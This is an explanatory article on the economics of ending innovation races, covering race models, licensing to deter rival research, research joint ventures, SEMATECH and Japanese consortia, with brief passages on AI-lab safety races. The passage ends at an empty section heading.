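# Ending an innovation race by licence, joint research, buyout or pledge

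## Why rivals in a race can gain by stopping it

An innovation race is a contest in which several developers spend on research and the first to succeed takes most of the reward. That reward, called the prize, is the private value of winning, such as the profit from a patent or from reaching a market first. It differs from the invention's value to society, which also includes what customers gain. Economists have modelled such races mathematically since the late 1970s. In the standard models, rivals who each do what is best for themselves spend more on research than would be best for them as a group. They can therefore all end up richer if they agree to stop racing and share the savings.

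Rivals can end a race by agreement in several ways. The developer closer to success, the leader, can license its technology to the laggard. An ex post licence is granted after the invention exists. An ex ante licence is granted while research is still under way, so the laggard can drop its own project and save the remaining cost. In *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, Gallini and Winter (1985) explain that an ex post licence replaces an inefficient production method, while an ex ante licence ends inefficient research. Rivals can also form a research joint venture, in which they share research costs, results or both but usually still compete to sell products. One rival can buy the other. It can also pay the other to stay out of the market for a time, as drug companies have done in patent disputes. Several patent owners can license their patents together through a patent pool, and a government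 can pool rivals' research for them, typically in wartime.

The last arrangement, a conditional exit pledge, needs no counterparty. A developer publicly promises to stop competing, and perhaps to help a rival, if a stated condition (the trigger) is met. In its charter, for example, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does.

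After the race ends, a joint venture may keep both laboratories running, while an ex ante licence, a payment to stay out or an exit pledge usually closes one. A buyer can keep both open or close one. Whether both stay open makes a big difference to how much the parties gain and how long everyone else waits for the innovation.

### The race model

The standard model comes from Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), which Lee and Wilde reformulated in 1980. Each firm's research has a success rate, h, which is the chance per year that the firm makes the discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. A firm with h = 0.5 working alone would take two years on average to make the discovery, and a higher rate costs more. In Loury's version a firm pays its whole research bill at the start and invests less as the number of rivals grows. Lee and Wilde instead have the firm pay continuously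 until somebody wins, which reverses that result, so it invests more when it has more rivals. In both versions the invention comes sooner with more firms, and each firm spends more than is best for the group.

Take two identical labs and a running cost. Lab 1 chooses a success rate h₁ and pays h₁²/2 a year until someone wins, and lab 2 does the same with h₂. The winner receives the prize W, the loser receives nothing, and both discount future money at a yearly rate r. The race is then worth this much to lab 1:

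V₁ = (h₁W − h₁²/2) / (r + h₁ + h₂)

The numerator is lab 1's expected net income per year while the race lasts, which is its yearly chance of winning times the prize, minus its yearly research spending. Dividing by the denominator converts that income into a present value. If the income never ended, the divisor would be r. Because it ends as soon as either lab succeeds, which happens at the combined rate h₁ + h₂, the divisor is r + h₁ + h₂.

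Lab 1 takes its rival's rate as given and chooses the h₁ that maximises V₁, which gives h₁ = W − V₁. The left side is the cost of a little more effort. The right side is the gain from success, which is the prize minus the value of still being in the race, since winning ends the race. The rule also explains Lee and Wilde's result. A faster rival makes a place in the race worth less, so a lab has less to lose by finishing quickly and works harder.

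With W = 1 and r = 0.1, when two labs race, each lab's h solves 1.5h² − 0.9h − 0.1 = 0, which gives h = 0.696. Each lab's place in the race is worth 0.304, and the invention takes 0.72 years on average.

Suppose instead that one owner controls both labs and keeps both open. A success in either lab now ends the work of both, so the owner wins the prize but loses the value of the whole enterprise, whereas a racing lab that succeeds gives up only its own stake. The owner therefore gains less from a success and slows each lab to 0.270. An owner who closes one lab runs the other somewhat faster, at 0.358.

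| | Two labs racing | Joint control, both labs open | One lab closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate per lab | 0.696 | 0.270 | 0.358 |
| Expected wait (years) | 0.72 | 1.85 | 2.79 |
| Chance of the invention within a year | 75% | 42% | 30% |
| Present value of the prize | 0.933 | 0.844 | 0.782 |
| Present value of research spending | 0.325 | 0.114 | 0.140 |
| Total value to the parties | 0.608 | 0.730 | 0.642 |

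### What the parties gain

The gain from a deal is the parties' total value under an agreement minus their total value if they keep racing. For joint control it is about 0.12, a fifth of what the race was worth to them. The prize's present value falls by 0.089 because it arrives later, but the parties save 0.211 in research costs.

Both sides can share in this. A lab that buys its rival must pay at least 0.304, since the rival can expect that much from racing on. It can afford up to 0.426 before it would do better to race. Any price in between leaves both better off. If the deal closes one lab the range is much tighter, from 0.304 to 0.338. (A positive gain does not guarantee an agreement, since rivals may disagree about who is ahead or distrust each other's promises.)

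A lab cannot get this gain by slowing down alone. If lab 1 cuts its rate to 0.270 without an agreement, lab 2's best reply is 0.567, not far below its racing rate. Lab 1's value then falls from 0.304 to 0.249, and lab 2's rises to 0.433. An informal understanding would be open to the same problem, because a lab could get 0.433 by cheating but only 0.365 by keeping to an even split. Labs therefore use contracts, payments and changes of ownership to end the race.

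The potential gain from stopping a race is larger when there are more racers. With three labs, each raises its rate to 0.809, and the three together are worth only 0.572. Joint control of all three would bring the total to 0.773, a gain of 0.20. If only two of them combine, their gain falls to about 0.02, while the third lab gains about 0.04 without joining. A deal that leaves out a capable rival may therefore barely justify its legal costs.

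All these figures assume that nobody is ahead. The success rate depends only on current spending, so a lab that has worked for ten years is no closer to the discovery than one that started yesterday. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the field, calls this discovery process "memory-less" and describes models that drop the assumption. In some of them, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up because it knows the leader can guarantee that it will succeed. A leader in that position has little reason to pay the laggard to stop. In others, the laggard spends more than the leader to catch up, while the leader relies on what it already knows. So the gain from a deal probably depends on how close the race is and what kind of research it involves.

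### Two labs or one

Closing a lab saves little because a lab's costs rise faster than its success rate. Two labs, each with a success rate of 0.270, reach a combined rate of 0.540 for a total of 0.073 a year. One lab would have to spend 0.146 a year, twice as much, to reach the same rate. The owner of a single lab therefore chooses a slower search, but still spends more on it in present value than the owner of two labs.

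The model also assumes that the labs' attempts are independent, so one may succeed where the other has not. Such parallel research raises the chance that somebody succeeds. Two labs that duplicate research by trying the same approach succeed or fail together, so closing one loses almost nothing. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) notes that "[p]arallelism need not imply waste". *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an early analysis for the US Air Force (Nelson, 1959), found that the case for competing projects is clearest when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

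Dasgupta and Maskin argue that races tend to produce too much duplication. When a firm moves to a less familiar approach, its rival becomes more likely to succeed in the cases where the firm fails. Society benefits from that insurance, but the firm earns nothing from its rival's success, so it stays too close to the approach everyone else is trying. A joint owner can correct this by sending the two labs in different directions. The worked example omits this benefit and to that extent understates what joint control can achieve.

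Economists who study mergers disagree over the same point. Federico, Langus and Valletti (2017), in *A simple model of mergers and innovation*, found that merging firms always cut their innovation effort, that outside rivals respond by raising theirs, and that total innovation tends to fall. Denicolò and Polo (2018), in *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation*, replied that this model assumes the merged firm spreads its research money across both labs. If the firm concentrates the money on one lab instead, they argued, a merger can increase innovation by ending duplication. They expect this more often when the two firms' projects are highly correlated and returns to research diminish slowly. The worked example has the opposite conditions, independent projects and quickly rising costs, so closing a lab brings the longest wait of all. Which case applies depends on the particular technology,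 and a buyer has an obvious interest in describing a rival's project as a duplicate.

### When a later invention harms the public, and when it helps

Every deal in the example delays the invention, by 1.13 years under joint control and by about two years if a lab closes. The delay can be a serious loss for the public, but the parties weigh only their own losses from it. Gilbert reports that studies have found a higher social than private return on research, so the prize understates the invention's value to society. If that value is ten times the prize, society loses about 0.89 from the delay under joint control and saves 0.21 in research spending. The example also holds the prize fixed, so it leaves out any higher prices customers might pay once the rivals stop competing to sell.

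Even if the prize understates the value of the invention, it may overstate what any one racer contributes. Dasgupta and Maskin observe that society cares whether someone solves a problem, but not who. They quote the biologist Peter Medawar, who said that if Watson and Crick had not found the structure of DNA, someone else would have, almost certainly Linus Pauling and almost certainly very soon. A winner who beats a rival by a month takes the whole prize for bringing the discovery forward by a month. *Distributional Competition* (2026) likewise contrasts the prize with the value to a planner, who would count only how much sooner the discovery comes than rivals would have made it. On this view, part of what racers spend only affects who wins, and a deal that ends such spending frees researchers and equipment for other work.

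Delay can also help when a technology is dangerous and people need time to learn how to handle it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs as they move from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research accumulates along the way, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. Slower labs therefore know more when they reach each stage, but they also spend more months exposed to its risks.

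In Gan's baseline, what the labs learn from safety research during a delay outweighs the added exposure from spending longer at a dangerous stage. If the research taught them nothing, delay would only add exposure. Racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule, which sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, extends the period to 69 months and lowers the probability to 4.1 percent. The 75 percent is an input that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats as the top of a range. The calculation shows how the mechanism works and does not estimate the actual danger. Like joint control in the worked example, the common rule serves the labs' interests and leaves out what customers lose by waiting. Restraint by one lab again achieves much less than a rule for all, because its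 rivals slow down only part of the way.

A shared danger can change what a deal has to do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. While the risk is low relative to the profit from further progress, each firm keeps going whatever its rival does, and only compensation or a binding contract would stop it. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if, and only if, the other stops too. Neither then needs a payment, but each needs to know quickly that the other has stopped. If the firms can see each other stop at once, they halt at or before a definite threshold in every equilibrium of the model. If they find out slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes is also an equilibrium.

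## Licensing a lead so that rivals stop their own research

A leader that pays a laggard to give up its research has to worry that the laggard will continue anyway. A licence can remove that worry. *Deterrence by market sharing* (Gallini, 1984) showed that a firm with a patented technology may license it to a potential entrant so that the entrant no longer finds it worthwhile to invent something better. The entrant is still free to do research, but it has less to gain because it already earns money in the market.

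### A worked example

Suppose a leader earns a monopoly profit of 100. A rival can spend 20 on research with a 50 percent chance of producing a better process. If the research succeeds, the rival earns 70 and the leader's profit falls to 20. If it fails, the rival earns nothing and the leader still earns 100. The rival's expected gain from the research is 0.5 × 70 − 20 = 15, so it goes ahead. This lowers the leader's expected profit to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60.

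Now the leader offers a licence for a fixed fee. If the rival accepts, both firms sell the product and earn 45 each before the fee. The leader needs a fee of at least 15 to match the 60 it expects without a deal. The rival would do better to continue its own research if the fee were above 30, so any fee between 15 and 30 suits both firms.

Once it has the licence, the rival could still do the research. Success would raise its profit from 45 to 70 and failure would leave it at 45, so it expects to gain 0.5 × 25 = 12.5. The research costs 20, so the rival stops. The licence fee doesn't affect this decision, because the rival has paid it either way.

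The deal raises the two firms' joint expected profit by 15. They lose 5 in expected market profit, because they are now certain to compete, but save the 20 that the rival would have spent on research. If the rival continued its research anyway, the pair would expect only 70 together, less than the 75 they expect without a licence. So the licence is worth granting only because it stops the research. Customers get two competing sellers immediately but lose an even chance of a better process.

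### Fees, royalties and copying

The result depends heavily on how the rival pays. Suppose it pays a royalty on each unit it sells, totalling 22.5, and for simplicity that profits before payment stay at 45. A rival that invents its own process no longer owes the royalty, so success now raises its profit from 22.5 to 70.

| Arrangement | Rival's profit without success | Rival's profit with success | Expected gain from research | Does it spend the 20? |
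|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 0 | 70 | 35 | Yes |
| Licence for a fixed fee (profits before the fee) | 45 | 70 | 12.5 | No |
| Licence for a royalty of 22.5 | 22.5 | 70 | 23.75 | Yes |

Cutting the royalty does not make a royalty-only licence work, because the rival resumes research whenever its royalty bill is above 15, and the leader will not license for less than 15. The leader can instead charge a small royalty and take the rest of the payment as an upfront fee.

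Royalties are nevertheless common. They raise the licensee's cost per unit, which keeps prices up, and they help when the buyer cannot judge a secret technology before paying for it. Many actual licences therefore probably discourage research less than the fixed-fee licence in the example.

The rival may also learn from the technology it licenses. If this raises its chance of success from 50 percent to more than 80 percent, research becomes profitable again, even under a fixed fee. Economists call this the boomerang effect, and it gives firms a reason to hold back their most advanced technology. One remedy is a grant-back clause, which obliges the licensee to license its improvements back to the licensor. The economist Jay Pil Choi examines the antitrust objection that such clauses weaken the licensee's incentive to do research and so limit rivalry in innovation. That same effect makes them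 attractive to a leader trying to stop a rival's research.

Easy copying also ends the rival's research, but it leaves the leader worse off. If the rival could copy the leader's technology for 10, it would earn 35 without a licence, more than the 15 it expects from research. After copying, it would have no more reason to do research than a licensee has. The leader would then earn only 45. It could license instead, but the rival would pay at most 10, since it could copy for that amount. The leader would therefore end up with at most 55, less than the 60 it expected when the rival had to invent.

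The prospect of copying or licensing also affects firms before anyone has invented anything. In *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (1987), Katz and Shapiro drop the assumption that the loser of a race gets nothing. A firm that can license or copy the winner's invention may benefit from coming second, and in some cases each firm would rather wait for the other to do the work.

### Choosing whom to license

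The example has only one potential entrant. A second outsider with the same research costs would do the research if success were worth more than 40 to it. The first licence might deter this outsider too, because it would face two established sellers instead of one and might earn less than 40 if it succeeded. If the reward stays above 40, the leader has to license the second outsider as well, and each extra seller reduces the profit available to share.

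The leader may also care which rival it lets in. Rockett (1990), in *Choosing the Competition and Patent Licensing*, studies a patent owner facing two possible entrants, one stronger than the other, perhaps because it is larger or has lower costs. The owner can license the weak one before the patent expires. The market then already has two sellers when protection ends, and the strong firm may expect too little profit to justify entering. This prolongs the owner's dominance beyond the life of the patent. Rockett presents cases in which this seems to have been an important motive. Unlike in Gallini's strategy, the leader never licenses the firm it wants to keep out.

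A leader may license a competitor without wanting to stop anyone's research. *Licensing in the Presence of Competing Technologies* (Arora and Fosfuri, 1998) offers another explanation, which requires several technology owners. In a standard model where firms compete by choosing how much to produce, if a monopolist earns 100, two firms earn about 44 each, three 25 each and four 16 each. A sole owner that licensed one competitor and took all of its profit would end up with 89, so it would refuse if no rival's research threatened it.

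With two owners, however, one that licenses an outsider on the same terms earns 50 instead of 44, because the other owner bears much of the loss from the added competition and earns only 25. The second owner then does better to license as well, which leaves each with 32, less than the 44 each would have earned if neither had licensed. Arora and Fosfuri give the example of the chemical industry, where Union Carbide, Himont and Mobil competed to sell licences for making polypropylene. In a later version, *Licensing the Market for Technology* (1999), they note that such firms might want to collude to license less.

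The size of the lead also matters. According to Arora and Fosfuri, in models where the owner of an innovation also sells the product, including one by Katz and Shapiro from 1985, the owner often licenses only minor innovations. A minor improvement doesn't drive the rival out of the market, so licensing it can cut the rival's costs and give the two firms a saving to share. If an invention is good enough to drive the rival out, the owner earns more by keeping it and having a monopoly. The leader in Gallini's model is an exception because its monopoly is at risk.

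### When licensing encourages research

Gallini's licence is granted after the leader has developed its technology (ex post) but before the rival's own research has produced a result (ex ante). The prospect of selling licences after winning increases a firm's incentive to race, while being able to license a good technology now reduces that incentive.

Gallini and Winter found that the availability of licensing encourages research when two firms start with similar production costs, but discourages it when one firm's costs are much lower. This is probably because a firm with a small cost advantage has little to offer its rival today, so the licence income from a future invention matters most. A firm with a large advantage can offer its rival a big saving at once, and the rival then gains less from inventing its own process. Licensing to deter a rival's research should therefore work best when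 the leader is well ahead but still fears being overtaken.

### Sharing results before the finish

Long research projects give rivals many chances to license. A leader may have solved the first part of a problem while a rival is still working on it. *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development* (Erkal and Minehart, 2008), a discussion paper from the US Justice Department's antitrust economists, examines when the leader will sell that intermediate result.

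In the basic model, two firms must each complete two steps before they can sell anything. Each firm pays a running cost c while it works, and both complete either step at the same success rate, α. A firm alone in the market earns π_M a year, and if both finish, each earns π_D a year. A firm that is ahead can license a step to the other for a fee. It will do so if the licence raises the two firms' combined value, because the fee can be set so that both gain.

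At the last step the comparison is simple. The leader has finished and the laggard has one step to go. Without a licence the leader earns π_M while the laggard spends c. With a licence each earns π_D at once. They therefore agree if

2π_D > π_M − c

Suppose the monopoly profit is 10 a year and research costs 1. The firms share the last step only if each would earn more than 4.5 when both sell.

Sharing the first step has an additional advantage, because the laggard might then finish first. If it does, the pair starts earning the monopoly profit sooner. When the firms do not expect to share the last step, they share the first if

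β(π_M + c) + (1 − β)(2π_D − π_M + c) > 0

Here β is a weight for the chance that the laggard finishes first, with more weight on profits that come sooner. It equals (α + r)²/(2α + r)², where r is the yearly discount rate. With α = 0.5 and r = 0.2, β is 0.34, and the results depend on how much profit survives competition:

| Yearly profit of each firm if both sell | Do they share the first step? | Do they share the last step? |
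|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 4.0 | Yes | No |
| 1.5 | No | No |

In all three rows, a laggard that gets no licence continues its research, since even 1.5 a year is enough to justify finishing. When laggards would continue without a licence, firms that share a late step also share the corresponding early one, and if cooperation breaks down, it breaks down near the end. Erkal and Minehart prove this for projects with two and three steps, and their numerical work suggests the same for longer ones. They also cite studies of actual alliances that fit the pattern. In biotechnology, most alliances began at the earliest stages of research, and in electronics and telecommunications equipment, direct competitors kept their alliances away from manufacturing and marketing.

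The order can reverse when competition would leave so little profit that a laggard might quit. A leader may then refuse to share the first step, hoping to finish the second while the laggard is still working on the first. The laggard would then quit, leaving the leader a permanent monopoly. If the laggard catches up instead, it will not quit as easily, and whichever firm finishes first may license the last step. But when competition is so fierce that a laggard would quit even one step from the end, the firms share the first step, because they will never have to compete in selling and sharing brings the monopoly profit sooner.

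A licence for the last step is more attractive when the laggard's research is expensive, because the licence saves more. A laggard that is good at early research but bad at late research can make licensing less attractive, because sharing the first step would start it on the late research, which it does at great cost. The two firms would do better still if the laggard stopped its research, but the model rules out such an agreement.

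Unlike Gallini's licence, the sale of an intermediate result does not stop the laggard's research. The laggard avoids repeating one step and goes on to the next, so the race becomes closer and often faster. The model also assumes that each firm can see the other's progress and that courts can enforce the licence. If progress is secret, a leader might reveal how far ahead it is by offering to sell.

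### Do licensees cut their own research?

There is little direct evidence on Gallini's argument, and the available studies measure something broader. Testing the argument would require licences from a leader to a rival that was working on a substitute, and a record of that rival's research before and after the licence.

The closest evidence comes from semiconductors. *Licensing in the Patent Thicket* (Siebert and von Graevenitz, 2010) covers 847 licensing contracts among 268 firms from 1989 to 1999, with 549 classed as ex ante and 298 as ex post. Siebert and von Graevenitz compared pairs of firms year by year and estimated that an ex ante licence reduced a pair's joint patent applications by about 12.5 applications, or 13 percent.

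In the raw figures, pairs with a new ex ante licence filed more applications, averaging 128 against 98 for pairs with no new licence. The reduction appears only in estimates that adjust for the size of firms' patent portfolios, other differences, and firms' choice of whether to license. The finding therefore depends on how well the statistical model captures that choice.

Patents are also an imperfect measure of research in this industry. A single product may use technology covered by many firms' patents, so chip makers build up large portfolios partly to bargain with. Two firms that have promised each other access to future patents need fewer of their own to defend themselves, and may file fewer while doing just as much research. Licences of this kind were most common between large firms with similar market shares, which is a different situation from a leader buying off a laggard.

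Siebert (2017), in *A structural model on the impact of prediscovery licensing*, extended the analysis to the whole industry. Prediscovery licences, another name for ex ante licences, reduced innovation by 10 percent over the same period, or 4,089 patents. They also raised semiconductor prices by 1 percent, which cost customers an extra $1.1 billion a year. Research joint ventures, by contrast, increased innovation. Siebert attributes the price rise to higher production costs, which suggests that the lost patents would have reflected real innovation. Research spending is again the weak point, because Siebert could not observe what firms spent on semiconductor research and had to estimate it from their total research budgets, as the study's online appendix explains.

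Studies of licensees in general give little sign that they stop inventing. *Fuel on the Invention Funnel* compared 266 licensees with similar firms that had not taken a licence, and found the licensees more likely to produce inventions, even within the class of technology they had licensed. This is evidence against the idea that licences usually discourage research, but it is weaker evidence about Gallini's case, since many firms take a licence because they plan to build on the technology, and the licensor may not be a rival.

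Ceccagnoli, Higgins and Palermo (2013), in *Behind the Scenes*, studied 94 drug companies from 1997 to 2005 and found that, on average, spending more on licences neither raised nor lowered the return on a further dollar of in-house research. The two kinds of spending complemented each other more in firms that were better at absorbing outside knowledge, worked across more fields or had more experience of licensing. A licence may therefore be least likely to stop a capable rival's research. *Dynamic Effects of Licensing and Knowledge Transfer across Research Stages* likewise treats drug licences as a source of knowledge that improves the licensee's own development work.

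Individual companies have nonetheless replaced their own research with licences. Ceccagnoli and colleagues report that GlaxoSmithKline closed its neuroscience programme in 2009 to free money for outside projects, on which it wanted to spend half its research budget. But GlaxoSmithKline was choosing how to spend its own money, and the projects it funded may not have come from competitors.

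## Joint research between rivals

A licence passes results from one firm to another, but each firm still sets its own research budget. Rivals that do research jointly can decide together how much each will spend, share all their results, or do both. These arrangements have very different effects on how much research gets done. Coordinating budgets without sharing results can leave customers worse off than no cooperation.

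### Budgets and results

The standard analysis is d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). In its model, two firms sell the same product and do research to cut their production costs. The result depends on the spillover, β, the share of one firm's research results that reaches its rival without payment. If firm 2's research cuts its own cost per unit by x₂, it also cuts firm 1's by βx₂. A firm pays γx²/2 for x units of research, so each further unit costs more than the last.

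After the research, the firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Firm 1 then sells

q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

Here a is the price at which nobody buys, A is the cost per unit before any research, and b measures how fast the price falls as the firms sell more. Firm 1's profit is bq₁² minus its research cost, so for a given research cost, its profit rises with its sales.

The term (2β − 1)x₂ is the effect of the rival's research on firm 1's sales. That research lowers firm 1's own cost by βx₂, which has a weight of two in its sales, and lowers the rival's cost by x₂, which has a weight of minus one. Firm 1 therefore loses from its rival's research when β is below one half and gains when β is above it.

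A firm that sets its budget alone ignores this effect on the other firm. Firms that set their budgets together take it into account, so the weight on each firm's research changes from 2 − β to (2 − β) + (2β − 1), or 1 + β. Research per firm is then

Separate budgets: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Coordinated budgets: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The second is larger only if 1 + β exceeds 2 − β, which requires β to be greater than one half. With a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2, firms that keep all their results to themselves (β = 0) each do 2.86 units of research when they compete and 1.25 when they coordinate. If each benefits fully from the other's research (β = 1), they each do 1.43 units when they compete and 4 when they coordinate. At β = 0.5, each does 2.22 units in either case.

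Sharing results amounts to raising β to 1. If the firms start with no spillover, they can therefore choose among four arrangements:

| | Research per firm | Fall in each firm's unit cost | Total output | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 2.86 | 2.86 | 8.57 | 10.2 |
| Coordinated budgets only | 1.25 | 1.25 | 7.50 | 12.5 |
| Shared results only | 1.43 | 2.86 | 8.57 | 16.3 |
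| Both | 4.00 | 8.00 | 12.00 | 20.0 |

Firms that only coordinate their research budgets act like a cartel. They earn more by agreeing not to outdo each other, and customers pay higher prices. Regulators have accused carmakers of something similar over emissions technology. Sharing discoveries alone doesn't benefit customers in this example, because each firm halves its research once it can rely on the other's. When the firms do both, neither can free-ride on the other's budget or lose sales to the other's discoveries, and research more than doubles.

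Kamien, Muller and Zang reached a similar conclusion in 1992. Kamien and Zang restate it in *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (1993): prices are lowest and profits highest when all the firms in an industry both share their results fully and coordinate their spending. They then ask whether competing ventures might do better than a single venture for the whole industry.

The example favours sharing by adding the two firms' results together, as if they never discovered the same thing. If both labs would have found the same improvements anyway, sharing adds much less. In a 1990 erratum to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin suggest that spillovers are larger for general, early-stage research than for work on a specific product, so coordinated budgets are more likely to increase research in the early stages.

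### Joint research in a race

Sharing is less attractive to firms in an innovation race, where only the winner profits from its research, than in the cost-cutting example, where both firms do. In the first worked example, joint control with both labs open coordinates the firms' budgets but does not share their results. Suppose now that the labs also exchange methods and data, and that this halves the yearly cost of reaching any given success rate, from h²/2 to h²/4.

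| | Success rate per lab | Expected wait (years) | Present value of research spending | Total value to the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.696 | 0.72 | 0.325 | 0.608 |
| Shared results only | 1.364 | 0.37 | 0.329 | 0.636 |
| Coordinated budgets only | 0.270 | 1.85 | 0.114 | 0.730 |
| Both | 0.400 | 1.25 | 0.089 | 0.800 |

Two labs that share research but keep racing gain very little, because sharing makes research cheaper and they put most of the saving into racing harder. Coordinating budgets is worth about four times as much to them as sharing, whereas in the cost-cutting example sharing was worth more. Racing labs should therefore be keener to agree on how much to spend than on what to share, even though society might prefer the opposite.

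Whether racing is better for society than joint control depends on how much the invention is worth to everyone else. In the first worked example, joint control saved research spending equal to 21.06 percent of the prize, but the delay reduced the invention's value by 8.91 percent. Racing is therefore better for society only if the invention is worth more than about 2.36 times the private prize. If the labs under joint control also share their results, as in the last row of the table, the threshold rises to about 5.3 because sharing makes the joint programme cheaper and quicker. Neither threshold allows for accidents, which would favour the slower path if people can use the extra time to prevent them.

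These labs innovate in a single step, so they have no intermediate results to pool. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) studies a two-stage race, including joint ventures in which the firms coordinate their early research and share what they find. Without a venture, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder still if the follower catches up. A venture that covers only the first stage leaves the firms level at the start of the second, and they compete hardest when they are level. It may therefore save duplicated work in the first stage without doing much to reduce competition in the second.

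### SEMATECH

The best-known American test of joint research is SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 US chip makers formed in 1987, when they were losing markets to Japanese producers. It worked on manufacturing methods and did not design or sell chips. Its budget was roughly $200 million a year, just under half of it from the Defense Department. Members could still do as much research of their own as they liked.

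*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes two possible effects of SEMATECH on its members' spending. If it committed them to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, their total spending would rise by at most their dues, about 1 percent of sales. If it let them share work they were all doing separately, their spending would fall.

Irwin and Klenow compared the consortium's members with other US chip firms, using financial accounts from 71 companies between 1970 and 1993. They adjusted for each firm's past research, its age and general industry trends. Membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. Members spent $2.2 billion on research in 1991, and an effect of about 1.4 percent implies they would have spent $300 million more without the consortium. Irwin and Klenow conclude that the savings came mostly from avoiding duplicated work.

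Members could have saved this much even if the joint research was not very good. If 14 members paid equal dues and public funds matched them dollar for dollar, each firm got access to $28 of research for every $1 it paid. On those assumptions, a saving of 1.4 percent of sales implies that each dollar of joint research replaced less than nine cents of a member's own research.

It is less certain that SEMATECH caused the fall. The accounts covered only six of the 14 members, and the firms had chosen whether to join. In the raw figures, members' research rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales, but other firms' rose more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. Of the five members that replied to Irwin and Klenow's questions, three reported no effect on their total research spending and two reported a reduction. *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003) describes the estimated effect as small and only marginally significant,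 which seems a little harsh, since the main estimates are all more than two and a half times their standard errors.

The more important gap is in the evidence on results. If members only stopped repeating each other's work, they should have innovated as fast as before for less money. Irwin and Klenow looked for an effect on productivity, but the figures for individual firms varied too much to show whether there was one. The industry recovered after 1987, but the dollar also fell, the United States made a chip trade agreement with Japan, and demand shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors.

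### Japanese consortia

Japan's government sponsored many research consortia throughout the 1980s, paying part of the cost and usually pressing members to share all their results. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that firms that frequently joined consortia became more productive in research and spent more on it, whereas SEMATECH's members had spent less.

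The choice of partners may explain some of the difference. SEMATECH brought together chip makers with similar problems, while Japanese officials looked for firms with complementary skills and often avoided direct rivals. In a model by Sakakibara, firms from different industries have more to learn from each other, and they do more research of their own to learn it.

In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara examined about 145 consortia that began between 1980 and 1992. They counted firms' patents in the technologies each consortium targeted, before, during and after the project, and compared members with similar non-members. In their strictest comparison, which controlled for lasting differences between firms, members obtained about 5 percent more US patents. Looser comparisons showed much larger gains, probably because stronger firms were more likely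 to take part.

Consortia did best when they worked on basic research and when their members already worked in similar technologies and so could use each other's findings. The benefit seemed smaller when members sold competing products, but that result was less reliable. A wider mix of industries brought no clear benefit. Larger budgets made little difference, although the budget figures are rough because Branstetter and Sakakibara had to assume that members split the costs equally.

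Some consortia may have done better than the average. Lechevalier, Ikeda and Nishimura estimated a 13 percent gain from government robot projects, according to ITIF's *Japanese Firms Increased Their Productivity in Robot Technology R&D After Cooperative Research* (2019).

### Free-riding and withheld knowledge

When firms share research results, each has a reason to let the others pay for the work. SEMATECH addressed this by requiring each member to contribute 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Irwin and Klenow argue that without this requirement, firms would have contributed almost nothing and relied on the other members.

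Outsiders could free-ride too. At first SEMATECH made equipment makers wait a year before selling non-members any machines developed with its help, and it reserved its own knowledge for members for two years. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly, and SEMATECH had dropped both rules by the mid-1990s, though members kept a right to early delivery.

The minimum payment of $1 million was 5 percent of revenue for a firm with sales of $20 million, and small chip makers complained that they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year. Among larger firms, LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their withdrawal in 1992 and Harris in 1993, all complaining that SEMATECH had turned from developing advanced processes to giving grants to equipment companies. Members had to give two years' notice, so they could not take the results and leave at once.

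Contributions of knowledge are harder to enforce, because nobody can easily tell whether a partner has revealed all it knows. A partner that holds back still learns from the others and keeps its own advantage. At SEMATECH, about 220 of the 400 technical staff came from member companies and worked at the consortium in Austin, Texas, for six to thirty months. Several executives told government auditors that technology spread most easily through this kind of personal contact.

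Japanese members had a particular reason to hold back, because many consortia, rather than the firms that did the work, owned the patents that came directly out of the project. Members' lead in patenting over other firms levelled off or shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when most projects were ending, and then grew sharply. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms delayed their applications until they could own the patents themselves. The firms may also have needed those years to turn joint research into inventions of their own. Some ran parallel projects in-house when a consortium's technology looked commercially promising, which brought back part of the duplication the consortium was meant to end.

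Majewski, cited by Erkal and Minehart, found that direct competitors are more likely than other partners to pay an outside organisation to do their joint research. This presumably lets them share the results without opening their laboratories to each other.

*Intellectual Property Disclosure as ‘Threat’* (Baker, Lee and Mezzetti, 2008) describes another way to enforce a promise to share. A firm that catches its partner cheating can license its technology to outsiders, who then compete with that partner. The threat works even if the injured firm cannot make the product itself, because it can license the technology to many outsiders. If each has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 97 percent. On this reasoning, firms should give a joint venture only a non-exclusive licence to their technology, so that they remain free to license others.

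### Collusion in selling

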